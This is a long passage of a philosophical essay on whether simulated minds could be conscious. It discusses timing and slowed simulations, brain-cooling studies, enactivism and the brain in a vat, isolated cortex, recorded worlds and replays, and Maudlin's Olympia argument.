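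Suppose we slow the Atari's processor and display chip, the television's beam and the fading of the glow on its screen, all by a factor of a thousand. The beam now takes 63.6 milliseconds to draw a line, but the processor still changes the settings at the right point along it, so the dots come out exactly as before. A full sweep of the screen takes nearly 17 seconds, so an ordinary person couldn't play the game, but a player slowed by the same factor would notice nothing wrong. The console's deadlines were fixed only because nobody could slow the television or the player.

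Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*, argue for physical time in a different way. Real computers have clocks, which let them do things they couldn't do just by counting steps. For example, a computer can treat two mouse clicks as a double-click if the time between them is short enough. Petters and Jung think theories of consciousness need real-time information too, because those theories have to explain how processes running in parallel coincide.

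Both examples still work if everything slows down equally. Two clicks count as a double-click because they are close together relative to how fast human fingers move, so a slowed user would need an equally slowed clock. Parallel processes that coincide at full speed still coincide when everything takes a thousand times longer. Inside a closed simulation, a simulated clock that counts steps can serve as that clock for a simulated user.

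So the argument from deadlines supports a relative requirement, that a mind must keep pace with whatever it deals with. It gives no reason why the mind and its world must together run at any particular rate. That absolute requirement needs a separate argument, which Ramezani tries to provide with his minimum density of events.

Campero and colleagues discuss a role for physical time as one of 14 challenges to digital consciousness. They place it at the level of algorithms and give it the lowest of their three degrees of force. In their view, it conflicts only with definitions of computational functionalism that treat the physical medium as irrelevant, not with the spirit of the theory. A functionalist can adopt a richer idea of a computational process, and a digital machine can satisfy it.

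Their verdict is easiest to accept if the timing is relative. In a closed simulation, the requirement that mind and world keep pace is consistent with even the letter of the view, since the two equations above express it without using seconds. Physical time matters only when the mind interacts with something outside the computer. An absolute minimum speed would be harder to reconcile with the spirit of the view, because two runs with the same mind, the same world and the same states could then differ in consciousness. It still wouldn't rule out digital consciousness, since an operator could meet it with a faster computer.

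### Cooling part of a living brain

Nobody can slow a whole animal and its surroundings by the same factor, but researchers can cool one part of a brain, which slows activity there while the rest of the animal and the world keep their normal speed.

Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, did this in zebra finches. An adult male repeats a phrase, or motif, lasting half a second to a second. They used a small device to cool HVC, a forebrain region that helps produce song. Motifs became between 16.9 and 44.9 per cent longer than normal in all ten birds. Under milder cooling, of up to 6.5°C, the motif lengthened by an average of about 2.8 per cent per degree. The syllables, the details within them and the silences between them all stretched, but the sound itself hardly changed.

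Long and Fee then cooled RA, the region that receives HVC's commands, in four birds. The motifs became slightly longer, but only because the device also cooled HVC a little. They suggest that HVC's neurons set one another off in a chain, and that cold adds a small delay at each one. RA and the vocal muscles respond quickly to each command, so they can follow a slow HVC as easily as a normal one.

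A larger mismatch disrupted the song of canaries. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports an experiment on seven males. Cooling HVC by up to 5°C stretched their syllables, as in the finches, but further cooling broke many of the complex ones into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* reproduces the breaking with a simulated circuit in which HVC also receives signals back from other parts of the song system. Cooling lengthens HVC's bursts of activity and delays some of the returning signals. A model in which commands only travel downwards can't explain the broken syllables. If the circular model is right, the canary's brain has the same difficulty as the slowed mind in the street, which couldn't hold a conversation even though it could listen to a recording.

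Small changes of rate are normal for a bird. Aronov and Fee found in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* (2012) that a male finch's brain warms up when he meets a female, and that this largely explains why he sings faster to her than when he is alone.

Temperature can also change how an animal judges the length of an interval it hears. In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023), Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues trained rats to report whether the interval between two tones was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds by poking their noses into one of two ports. The researchers then changed the temperature of the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in timing and choosing actions. Cooling it made all 11 rats answer "short" more often. Six of the rats had an improved device that could cool the striatum by 2.7 or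 5.1°C or warm it by 1.5°C. In these rats, stronger cooling produced a larger shift, and warming made them answer "long" more often. Temperature had the greatest effect on judgements of intervals close to 1.5 seconds.

A slow internal clock would explain this. If it ran ten per cent slow, for example, it would register an interval of 1.62 seconds as about 1.46, and the rat would choose "short". In four other rats, under anaesthesia, cooling stretched patterns of activity in the striatum and warming compressed them. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, had already found that this activity runs faster when a rat judges an interval to be longer and slower when it judges it to be shorter. But Monteiro and colleagues didn't record from cooled neurons during the task, so the link between the slowed activity and the changed choices is partly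 an inference.

Cooling didn't slow the rats' movements in the same way. Warming and cooling both reduced their average speed slightly, which is evidence that the cold didn't simply make the animals sluggish. Cooling the motor cortex, which lies above the striatum, had a significantly smaller effect on the choices of four other rats.

The cooled rats' behavior also fits the idea that timing is relative. Their dividing line between "short" and "long" moved to a longer interval, so it took a longer interval than before to leave a rat undecided. Stretching the stimulus compensated for the slower brain region, much as slowing the street compensates for a slower mind.

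Evidence from people is less clear. *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* reports that the participants who most underestimated a time interval also showed the largest drop in how fast they gathered evidence for a decision. The researchers had expected the opposite. Many participants found the warm condition hard, so they may have lost concentration.

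These experiments all measure behaviour and timing, not experience directly. When a rat chooses the "short" port, it has classified an interval, but we can't tell from its choice how long the interval felt, or whether it felt like anything. The changes are also tiny compared with a thousandfold slowing, and cooling the tissue further would not bring them much closer. When Long and Fee cooled RA by 10°C in anaesthetised birds, its neurons almost stopped firing spontaneously.

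## Does a mind need a world to be conscious, and would a simulated one do?

The person in the closed simulation has a street to look at, a stove to burn a hand on and friends to talk to. Suppose the operator deletes all of it and runs the mind alone. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* takes it for granted that a mind needs an environment, and many people share the hunch, but they can mean at least four things by it:

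- A mind needs a world now, as a partner that affects it and that it affects in return.
- A mind needs to have had a world at some time, because contact with a world formed it.
- A world settles what experiences are about, but not whether there are any.
- Consciousness is defined only relative to some context, so it makes no sense to call a system conscious on its own.

Someone who thinks only a mind's past interactions with a world matter can accept that it would stay conscious if the operator deleted its simulated street today. Someone who thinks the world only determines what experiences are about would expect a mind without a world to go on having headaches. Only the view that a mind must have a world to interact with now clearly implies that its experience would stop.

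That demand comes mainly from the enactive approach in cognitive science. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2012) describe consciousness as something a living body does as it regulates itself and interacts with its environment. On this view, perceiving is a way of interacting with the world, and an inner state merely caused by the world would not be enough. Landgrebe and Smith's related demand, for chaotic interaction with an environment, is harder for machines to meet. Campero and colleagues call this type of objection "dynamic coupling". They also warn that "enactivism" covers several different objections, including the claim that only something that is part of a living system can be conscious.

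### What the vat would have to do

The brain in a vat is the usual objection to the view that a conscious mind needs something present to interact with. In this thought experiment, surgeons remove a brain, keep it alive in a tank, and connect its nerves to a computer that supplies the same impulses they normally receive. Most people expect the brain's experiences to continue as before. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, think people still have this intuition only because nobody has worked out what the vat would have to do.

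The vat would need to send more blood, moment by moment, to whichever part of the brain was becoming more active. It would also need to respond to the brain's signals. A brain short of glucose makes the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, which raise blood sugar, so the vat would need something that responded in the same way. And because most of the brain's activity starts within the brain, no outside controller could plan for its needs. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that any vat that worked would be a substitute body, able to regulate itself and deal with the world outside, and under the brain's control. If so, the story doesn't support the idea that a brain can be conscious on its own.

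Cosmelli and Thompson are probably right that the brain would need a substitute body to keep it going. It is less clear that this body would be part of what makes up the experience. An oxygen cylinder can keep a fire burning without being part of the fire. They answer that nobody has a good criterion for separating the causes of consciousness from its constituents, especially in a system whose parts all affect one another. That seems true, but without a criterion they can't show that the body is a constituent either, and they offer their conclusion only as a default assumption.

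The argument is much weaker for a simulated brain. Simulated neurons don't starve unless the programmer makes them, so the simulation could leave out blood and sugar or include a whole body that supplies them. Anyone who still objects must think either that real metabolism matters to consciousness or that a simulated body doesn't count as a body.

### Minds with little contact

Illness, drugs and sleep can remove parts of a human brain's contact with the world. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) collects such cases and defines an island of awareness as a conscious stream whose contents do not depend on present sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement.

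In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem typically cuts every motor pathway except the one for blinking and vertical eye movements. Patients can often communicate with their eyes, and are plainly conscious. Some lose even these eye movements, and Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that they remain conscious. During dreams, the brain largely shuts out sensory signals and inhibits the neurons that drive the muscles. At certain doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the body and the outside world well enough for surgery, yet some patients later describe vivid and occasionally terrifying experiences.

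The most extreme natural case is a severe form of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Patients can become completely paralysed while many of their sensory nerves also fail, and they may seem brain-dead. The few brain recordings from such patients show normal waking activity or only mild slowing. Patients who recover tend to be confused and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

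| Case | Signals in | Movement out | Earlier contact with a world | Evidence of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete locked-in syndrome | Yes | None | Yes | Strong |
| Dreaming | Mostly shut out | Mostly inhibited | Yes | Reports on waking |
| Ketamine, at some doses | Blocked | Blocked | Yes | Later reports, from some patients |
| Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | Mostly blocked | None | Yes | Brain recordings, some later reports |
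| Surgically isolated cortex | None, except smell in some patients | None | Yes | None direct |
| Brain tissue grown in a laboratory | None | None | No | None direct |

Most of this evidence is memories that people reported after regaining contact with the world, and a sceptic could say that they made the experiences up on waking. As a partial check, Bayne and colleagues point to the index that Casali and colleagues built from the brain's response to magnetic pulses, which also detects dreaming and ketamine experiences while they are supposed to be happening. But researchers validated the index partly against reports of this kind, so it isn't independent evidence.

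On balance, these cases are strong evidence that experience doesn't need a rich two-way exchange with the outside world while it is happening. An enactivist can reply that a dreaming brain still interacts with the body, because it regulates breathing, temperature and heartbeat. But requiring a body is a much weaker demand than requiring a real street. Regulating the body also doesn't explain the dream street, where the dreamer sees buses and talks to people that only the dreamer's brain is producing. A dream resembles a closed simulation, in which one system produces both the person and the surroundings.

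### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by hemispherotomy. They cut the diseased half of the cortex off from the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The connected hemisphere keeps the child conscious, but the child can't tell what, if anything, goes on in the isolated one.

Early evidence came from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) studied two children in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*. A computer classifier grouped the activity of the isolated cortex with that of minimally conscious patients. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) examined the default-mode network, a set of regions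 that becomes more active when people daydream or remember. Only eight of their 26 patients had an isolated hemisphere with little enough damage in those regions to analyse. In these eight, activity in the parts of the network still rose and fell together as in healthy people, but the usual opposition between the network and other regions was weaker.

Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so they conclude only that the isolated hemisphere meets one condition. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* that the same connectivity can persist in coma, general anaesthesia and deep sleep, so even this conclusion may overstate the case for consciousness in the isolated hemisphere.

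Colombo and colleagues instead used EEG to study ten children, who were 2 to 11 years old when recorded before surgery. Surgeons isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers compared recordings of the awake children from up to a year before the operation with recordings from about 7 to 35 months after it, excluding stretches with epileptic activity.

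After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles a second became stronger in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The researchers also measured how steeply the signal's power falls from low frequencies to high ones. This measure, called the spectral exponent, tracks the level of consciousness across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. The fall was steeper on the isolated side in all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the connected cortex looked awake, while the isolated cortex fell between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep.

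The isolated cortex's activity resembled ordinary sleep, but it lacked sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Its slow waves were also smaller and longer than those of sleeping children.

Slow waves count against rich experience because they reflect moments when cortical neurons fall silent together, interrupting the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness requires. People also often report no experience when woken from non-REM sleep, though many report dreams. In three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, between 22 and 50 per cent of reports were of no experience, and a recent survey put the figure at around 70 per cent for the deepest stage. But people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious with strong slow waves, and scalp electrodes can miss local patches of different activity. So Colombo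 and colleagues claim only that the pattern fits absent or reduced awareness.

Even if the isolated cortex has no experience, losing the world may not be the reason. The operation also cuts off the signals from the brainstem and thalamus that keep the cortex awake. Colombo and colleagues think this is the main cause of the slow waves, because the other hemisphere also lost its connections to the opposite side, but its activity didn't slow. Since the isolated hemisphere is in something like deep sleep, we can't learn much from it about whether an awake mind needs surroundings.

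A whole brain outside a body would test the question better, because it would keep its own arousal systems. Bayne and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vrselja and colleagues connected pig brains, up to four hours after death, to a machine that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Some cellular functions returned and lasted for several hours, but there was no sign of brain-wide activity. The machine's solution also suppressed neural activity, so we can conclude little from its absence. Without that suppression, researchers might look for complex activity. The title of a reply by GIGA-Consciousness, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, hints that they might find complexity without awareness.

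### What an earlier world contributes

The people in these cases all had a world before losing it. A dream of a street draws on streets the dreamer has seen, so dreams can't refute the claim that a mind must once have had a world to be conscious.

Cerebral organoids are a possible case of consciousness without a world. Researchers grow these small structures from stem cells, and some produce electrical waves that resemble those of premature babies, though they have never had any contact with a world. Bayne and colleagues leave open whether an organoid could be conscious, and ask whether sufficiently rich activity can develop in tissue without a history of interaction.

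Past contact with a world may matter only because it gives a brain the right organisation. It may be the only practical way to do so, just as practice is the only practical way to become a pianist. If so, anything else that produced the same organisation would do equally well, and a simulation of a scanned adult brain would already have that organisation from the adult's past. On a stricter view, the history itself matters, so two systems that are now exactly alike could differ in whether they are conscious because their pasts differed.

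The stricter view could have the odd consequence that two simulations in identical states differ in whether they are conscious. Suppose one computer reaches state 5,000 after simulating a person's long life in a town, and another starts in that state because a faulty random-number generator wrote it into memory. Both then go through the same states, but on the stricter view the first person might have a headache at step 6,000 while the second feels nothing.

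Ned Block, whom Thompson and Cosmelli criticise, would reject that result for brains. He holds that if the right brain state came about by chance, the experience would occur. That brain would have the same phenomenal content as an ordinary one but not the same representational content. It might have a sensation just like that of seeing a red bus, but the sensation wouldn't represent a bus as ours does.

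The philosopher Fred Dretske explained why history should make this difference. He argued that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, as a fuel gauge represents the level in the tank. In his view, mental states get their functions from natural selection or learning, so states that arose by chance have none and aren't about anything. Someone can accept this and still agree with Block that the world determines only what experiences are about.

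Dretske thought that what an experience is like is determined by what it represents, and he accepted that a being with no suitable history would have no experiences. He and Block therefore disagree about whether the feel of an experience can be separated from what it represents. If it can, the lone mind still has its headache even though, without a world, its states aren't about anything. Otherwise, the random-number generator has produced someone who complains of headaches but has never had one.

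### Consciousness relative to what?

In the discussion of *The conscious tape*, one commenter summarises two proposals by other users. David Allen suggests defining consciousness relative to a context in which it can be interpreted, and Jacob Cannell suggests consciousness needs some environment to be well defined.

The talk of context in the thread is mostly about levels of description, though these comments sound like demands for surroundings such as a street. One commenter gives the example of a computer playing chess against itself. Someone who looks at the monitor sees a game, but someone who could examine only the computer's quarks would never find one. The same commenter sees no problem with a single consciousness that interacts with no others, though it might be "like a feral child", so the context doesn't have to include another mind.

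It is hard to see how this could settle whether anyone has a headache. Whether a game of chess appears in a description depends on the vocabulary we choose, but a headache seems to hurt whatever vocabulary anyone uses. Another commenter proposes to separate being conscious *within* a system from existing in a conscious way, which further requires that the system be reality. On that proposal, the simulated person is conscious within the simulation, and the question of whether anything hurts is still there under a new name. (A world might also limit how we may interpret a set of states, which matters more for a record that nobody runs.)

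The commenter who summarises Allen's and Cannell's proposals also asks whether we should switch on a dormant machine that contains a person but has no input devices. The person would wake to "a life of dreams and dark solitude", and the commenter isn't sure that waking them would be kind. Some of the hunch that minds need worlds may come from how dreadful a life without one sounds, but such a life could only be dreadful for someone who was conscious.

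### Are simulated streets real?

If a mind does need a world, whether the closed simulation provides one depends partly on whether a simulated street is a real street. Chalmers argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that if we are living in a lifelong computer simulation, the objects around us are made of bits but are as real as objects made of atoms.

His argument relies on the view that physics describes things by their structure and the roles they play. A photon is whatever plays the photon role, and space is whatever plays the role of space. Space plays its role if things move through it continuously, things that are close together interact more, and things at a certain distance tend to cause experiences of something at that distance. In a simulation, digital properties would play these roles, so words like "photon" and "distance" would have referred to those properties all along.

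Terry Horgan objects that a brain in a vat is mostly wrong about its surroundings, because it experiences spatial properties that nothing around it has. Chalmers partly agrees. Our experience does seem to present an absolute space and colours that lie on the surfaces of things. But according to physics, nobody's surroundings are like that. We can still truly say that apples are red and that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall, and Chalmers thinks that people in a simulation could speak just as truly about their own apples.

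If Chalmers is right, the simulated person's thoughts about the bus are about a real, digital bus. That would satisfy someone who wants a world to settle what experiences are about, but it doesn't establish that there are any experiences. On Chalmers's account, the digital properties are spatial partly because they cause spatial experiences, so it would be circular to use the reality of the simulated street to prove that somebody experiences it. Chalmers doesn't argue this way, and he defends the possibility of digital consciousness separately. He is also interested in an account of space that doesn't mention experience, which would remove the circularity, but he hasn't settled whether one is possible.

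### Is simulated coupling coupling?

A critic can agree that the street is real in some sense but deny that the simulated person is coupled to it. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, distinguishes two senses of simulating a process. A computer can represent the process by calculating one value after another, or a machine can realise it by containing a materially different version of the process whose parts stand in the right relations. A computer that very quickly wrote numbers to memory addresses standing for points in a brain would represent the brain's electrical rhythms but would not have such rhythms itself.

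The same distinction applies to coupling. When a simulated hand touches a simulated stove, the computer changes the numbers that stand for the hand and the stove, without anything actually touching. One could say that the machine contains only a description of a person coupled to a stove.

But the numbers do affect one another. If the stove's temperature in memory had been different, the processor would have computed a different state for the hand, and if the hand had moved sooner, the processor would have computed a different state for the stove. This is two-way causal influence, and it physically happens in the hardware. However, it runs through a processor and isn't the kind of influence it represents, which is Godfrey-Smith's point about relations that merely map onto the right ones. Whether this matters depends on whether consciousness is more like heating, which a simulated fire doesn't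 do, or like adding, which a simulated pocket calculator does. Functionalists think it is more like adding, so the example of the fire won't persuade them.

More broadly, Godfrey-Smith doubts substrate independence, the idea that the same mind could exist in very different materials. He treats it as a matter of degree and thinks there isn't much of it. He draws on Bruno van Swinderen's work on flies, in which individual nerve impulses and large-scale electrical rhythms affect each other. If a neuron fires slightly later, it takes part in the activity of a different group of cells. He argues that copying such a system exactly in another material isn't realistic, because something will always take a millisecond more or less. He says he would bet on this picture of the brain, but admits that he can't show that substrate independence is false.

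He uses the same point against arguments about replacing a brain's neurons one at a time. If each replacement slightly changes the timing, it also slightly changes behaviour, so we have no reason to assume that experience stays the same. This is a reasonable objection to Chalmers's series of people with more and more silicon in their heads. It is weaker against a simulation whose clock the operator slows by one per cent at a time, because every simulated impulse still arrives at the same step and every report stays exactly the same. Godfrey-Smith would probably not be reassured, since he thinks that an experience whose physical basis lasts a millisecond longer is already slightly different. But then he needs a reason to time the process by a clock outside the simulation. His objection about memory addresses doesn't have this problem, and it applies to simulated minds at every speed, with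 or without a simulated world.

Landgrebe and Smith also use chaos to argue against simulated partners. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two similar starting points lead to very different outcomes, so a computer that rounds its numbers will soon diverge from the real street it is simulating. But the simulated person doesn't need an exact copy of that street, and a simulation that diverges from it can still provide a suitable world. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no computation can produce the right kind of interaction, which is a much stronger claim than that no computation can predict the actual interaction.

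Some people who think a world is essential leave room for a simulated one. A LessWrong commenter suggests that consciousness may require a mind with sensors and a body in a real-time environment, and raises the possibility that this environment could be simulated. In a closed simulation, "real-time" can only mean that the environment keeps pace with the mind.

### Where the mind stops and the world starts

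The closed simulation is a single computation, and its rule F does not distinguish the grid cells that make up the mind from those that make up the street. We can still split the state, as before, into a mind m, which the computer updates by rule A, and a world w, which it updates by rule B. They are linked only in that A's result depends on w and B's result depends on m. Physically, this link is the same kind of data transfer between memory cells that occurs within the mind.

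We could also draw the boundary between the system and its world at the skin, the skull or the retina. If we draw it around the whole grid, the system has no input and no world. If we draw it down the middle of the simulated brain, each hemisphere is coupled to the other. The person's headache surely doesn't depend on where we draw the line, so requiring only that a system be coupled to something outside it is too easy to meet, since almost any system with two interacting parts qualifies.

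Someone who thinks consciousness requires a world might say that a world must carry on by its own rule when the person does nothing, and that what the person senses must change in a regular way as they move. A simulated street passes both tests. One hemisphere of a brain, considered as the other's surroundings, does badly on the second test. But a dream street seems to do badly on the first, since it is doubtful that it carries on when the dreamer isn't attending to it, and dreamers are conscious. A stricter definition of a world therefore makes it harder to believe that experience needs one.

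### A recorded world

The operator could replace the simulated street with a recording. While the simulation runs normally, the computer saves the sequence w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on. Later, the operator starts the mind again from the same first state and feeds it the saved values r(n) = w(n) instead of a live street:

m′(n+1) = A(m′(n), r(n)).

The mind goes through exactly the same states as before, because it starts in the same state and the rule receives the same input at every step. If the person caught a ball in the live run, they raise their hand at the same step in the new one, and the recording supplies the feel of the ball landing in it. Nothing they do affects the recording, but they would still say that the world was responding to them.

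Deleting the street and playing the mind a recording leaves its states unchanged, so the person has nothing to notice. If the operator instead sends the mind nothing, its states change, and the person notices the dark and the silence. They might then begin to dream or hallucinate, as many paralysed patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome do.

The recording works only because the simulation is deterministic. Cosmelli and Thompson object that brain-in-a-vat stories treat the brain as something an outsider can control by choosing its inputs, and they are right about a living brain. Its activity would soon differ from the earlier run, and then the person might keep their hand down and still feel a ball land in it. One flipped bit could eventually cause the same kind of mismatch for the simulated person. If the rule for the mind uses random numbers, the operator has to record those too.

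If a mind needs a partner that responds to it, replacing the partner with a perfect recording should end the experience. The operator could switch between the live street and the recording during a headache, and the pain would have to stop and start while the person's states and complaints stayed the same. Thompson and Cosmelli cite Lawrence Shapiro's question about what would explain a difference in the mind of a brain in a vat if its inputs were exactly what they would be in a body. An enactivist can answer that the missing interaction explains it, because perceiving consists of interacting. That may be a good reason to deny that the person perceives the ball, but a dreamer doesn't perceive the dream street either and still has an experience of one.

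The nearest human comparison is complete locked-in syndrome. Patients hear the ward but can't influence it by moving, so it affects them while they have almost no effect on it. They do still affect their own bodies, and unlike the simulated person, they know that their efforts to move have failed. But if they are conscious, experience can continue in a world that doesn't respond, and it is hard to see why a world that only seems to respond would end it.

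The recording also replaces only the simulated world. The computer still calculates each state of the mind from the one before, and it would have calculated a different state if the operator had changed the recorded ball to a brick.

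## Is a replay of recorded states conscious?

Suppose the operator replays the mind as well as the street, loading every state of the closed simulation from its trace instead of calculating it. The person raises a hand, catches the ball and complains of a headache at the same steps as before.

Long gaps make this replay harder to dismiss. In a run at one step a year, an engineer could disconnect the processor just before a tick and copy state 5,001 from the disk instead. Copying the state takes a microsecond, as computing it would have, and for the next year the memory holds exactly what it would have held anyway. If the engineer does this at every tick of a simulated second, the replay differs from the slow run for a total of a hundredth of a second in 10,000 years. If a headache occurs in the held states, it is hard to see how so brief a difference could remove it. But if headaches occur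 in the transitions, the simulated person could have felt one only during that hundredth of a second, all of which the engineer has replaced.

### What the replay leaves out

An ordinary run and a replay follow different equations:

run: s(n+1) = F(s(n))

replay: m(n+1) = T(n+1)

Here T(n) is the state that the computer saved at step n, so m(n) and s(n) are equal at every step. The argument that the replay is conscious depends on this equality. If what a person feels depends only on which states occur and in what order, the person should feel as much pain in the replay as in the run.

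The case against a replay being conscious is that none of its states causes the next, just as no frame in a film of falling dominoes pushes the frame after it. In the original run, each state depends on the one before, but in the replay it depends only on the step number. Suppose the operator turns off a simulated stove in state 5,000. In the run, the person's hand stays unburnt, but in the replay, the computer loads state 5,001 from the disk and the stove is hot again. The two therefore differ in counterfactual structure, which is what a system would have done had its input or state been different. The replay would have done the same thing whatever its state had been.

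Someone who thinks the replay is conscious can answer that the operator never touched the stove. All the differences described so far between the replay and the original run concern things that didn't happen, and it is puzzling that whether the simulated mind has a headache should depend on them.

### Maudlin's lazy machine

The philosopher Tim Maudlin built an argument against computational theories of consciousness on this puzzle. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little a machine could physically do while still running a program that supposedly produces, say, a toothache. He argues that three claims can't all be true:

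- **Sufficiency:** any machine that runs the right program on the right input has the toothache while it does so.
- **Necessity:** nothing has a toothache unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience:** two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, over that period.

Maudlin supports Supervenience by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05, and stimulating part of a brain produces a sensation at the time of the stimulation. He uses Supervenience only to rule out that an inert object with no causal contact with a system could create or destroy the system's experience.

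Maudlin's construction begins with Klara, a Turing machine that runs the program. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. On a given input, Klara always visits the troughs in the same order, so Maudlin arranges them in that order. Where Klara would return to an earlier trough, he adds another one further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.

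He then replaces Klara with a mechanical arm that travels along the row once. It fills some troughs from a hose and knocks the plugs out of others, making every change Klara would have made, in the same order. The arm would move the same way whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't computing anything of interest and, by Necessity, has no toothache. Its run is in effect a replay of Klara's, though it reproduces the changes to the tape instead of loading complete states.

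Maudlin next restores the missing counterfactual structure. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the trough's normal water level for that point in the run. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at that level, the float stays still. If not, the float moves and pulls a chain that removes a wooden block from the gears of a spare copy of Klara, while another chain stops the arm. The spare copy is already in the right state to take over from that step. A run of N steps needs N + 2 copies, so a toothache that takes 10,000 machine steps needs 10,002.

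Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. Whatever the troughs contain, Olympia goes through the states and makes the changes that the program requires, so by Sufficiency it has a toothache when it runs on the original tape. But during that run no float moves and none of the spare Klaras is used, so the physical activity is the same as when the arm worked without the copies. Supervenience therefore implies that the experience is the same with or without the copies, while the other two claims together imply that it differs.

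Two smaller changes make the conflict clearer. In one, a thin piece of metal hangs between the stationary gear teeth of every spare Klara without touching them. The spare Klaras would now jam if a float released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should vanish. In the other, the chains rust over many runs until they would snap if pulled. The toothache should stop at the run where they become too weak, although nothing pulls them before or after.

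A computationalist might say that Olympia's activity does change when the counterfactuals change. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball machine. If we remove pins that the ball never goes near, the ball takes the same path as before. Removing them changes what would have happened after a different push, but it doesn't change any process on the board.

Maudlin also applies the point to brains. Suppose every neuron fires in the same way during two periods, and between them someone cuts a synapse that played no part in either. He thinks the computationalist must allow that the person might have been conscious only in the earlier period. This version is weaker than the Olympia argument, in which the metal strips disable all the spare machinery at once. One lost synapse leaves nearly all of a brain's counterfactual structure in place, so a functionalist can say that the program has barely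 changed.

Maudlin argues that running a program isn't enough for consciousness, but allows that it may be necessary. He gives no weight to the intuition that water pipes or beer cans can't be conscious. He objects that in Olympia, some parts carry out the actual activity and others are there only to handle different inputs, whereas in a brain the same parts do both.

### Replies to Maudlin

One reply is to give up Supervenience. Proponents of integrated information theory already hold that a silent neuron can contribute to experience if it could have fired, and one could say the same of the idle Klaras. But then a strip of metal that touches nothing can end a toothache, which Maudlin finds incredible.

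Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Along these lines, one could say that Olympia and Klara fit the same table of rules but don't carry out the same computation when the tape is normal.

The best-known reply of this kind is Colin Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008), which accepts that consciousness depends on activity and proposes that computation does too. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain circumstances, as a glass tends to break when hit. On Klein's account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing it. Machinery needed only for other inputs is superfluous, so a system can implement a program running on some inputs without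 implementing it running on others.

If every gear that the toothache run doesn't use were removed from Klara, the remaining gears would still respond to the troughs and to one another, so on Klein's account the stripped machine could still compute the toothache. But Olympia's arm doesn't respond to the water levels, whether or not the spare Klaras are there. So Olympia presumably isn't running the program while the arm moves, with or without the metal strips. This account requires a stricter idea of implementation, on which having the right table of rules isn't enough.

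In a 2012 paper on computational theories of experience, subtitled "Between a Rock and a Hard Place", Gary Bartlett argued that Klein's attempt fails. Bartlett holds that a genuine computing system must be sensitive to its input, because otherwise rocks and pails of water would count as computing too. He doesn't think Klein can meet this requirement while also holding that experience depends on activity alone. The stripped Klara illustrates the worry, because it has only the gears for one input left. It would jam if a trough had the wrong level, so it begins to look like another arm that can do only one thing.

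Klein could perhaps answer by considering each part separately. A logic gate in a stripped computer can still give either output, depending on its inputs, even if the computer as a whole can handle only one input. That seems enough to distinguish the gate from Olympia's arm, though it leaves open how finely to divide a machine into parts. Considering the parts separately also distinguishes a run from a replay. The memory cells in a replay exercise a disposition to copy, since they store whatever the disk sends them, but not a disposition to apply F.

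The dispute doesn't depend on whether a rock can compute. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument against computationalism doesn't rely on such cases, and that Maudlin assumes counterfactual requirements can exclude them.

### Replaying a brain

A replay could also take place in living tissue. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording every nerve impulse in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They ask readers to start by assuming that the firing of neurons causes consciousness, and then to say after each of several changes whether she still sees green.

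They begin by playing the recording back into the same neurons. A voltage clamp, a device that holds a cell's voltage at a chosen value by supplying current, makes every neuron fire exactly as before, overriding the neuron's other inputs. Her finger presses the button because the clamp also drives the neurons that control movement. Next, they use light to block all the synapses between neurons in her brain. Every neuron still fires on time, and she still presses the button. Finally, they cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive, and play the recording into it and the rest of her brain. If they keep repeating the surgery, they eventually have single neurons scattered over any distance, each still firing on schedule.

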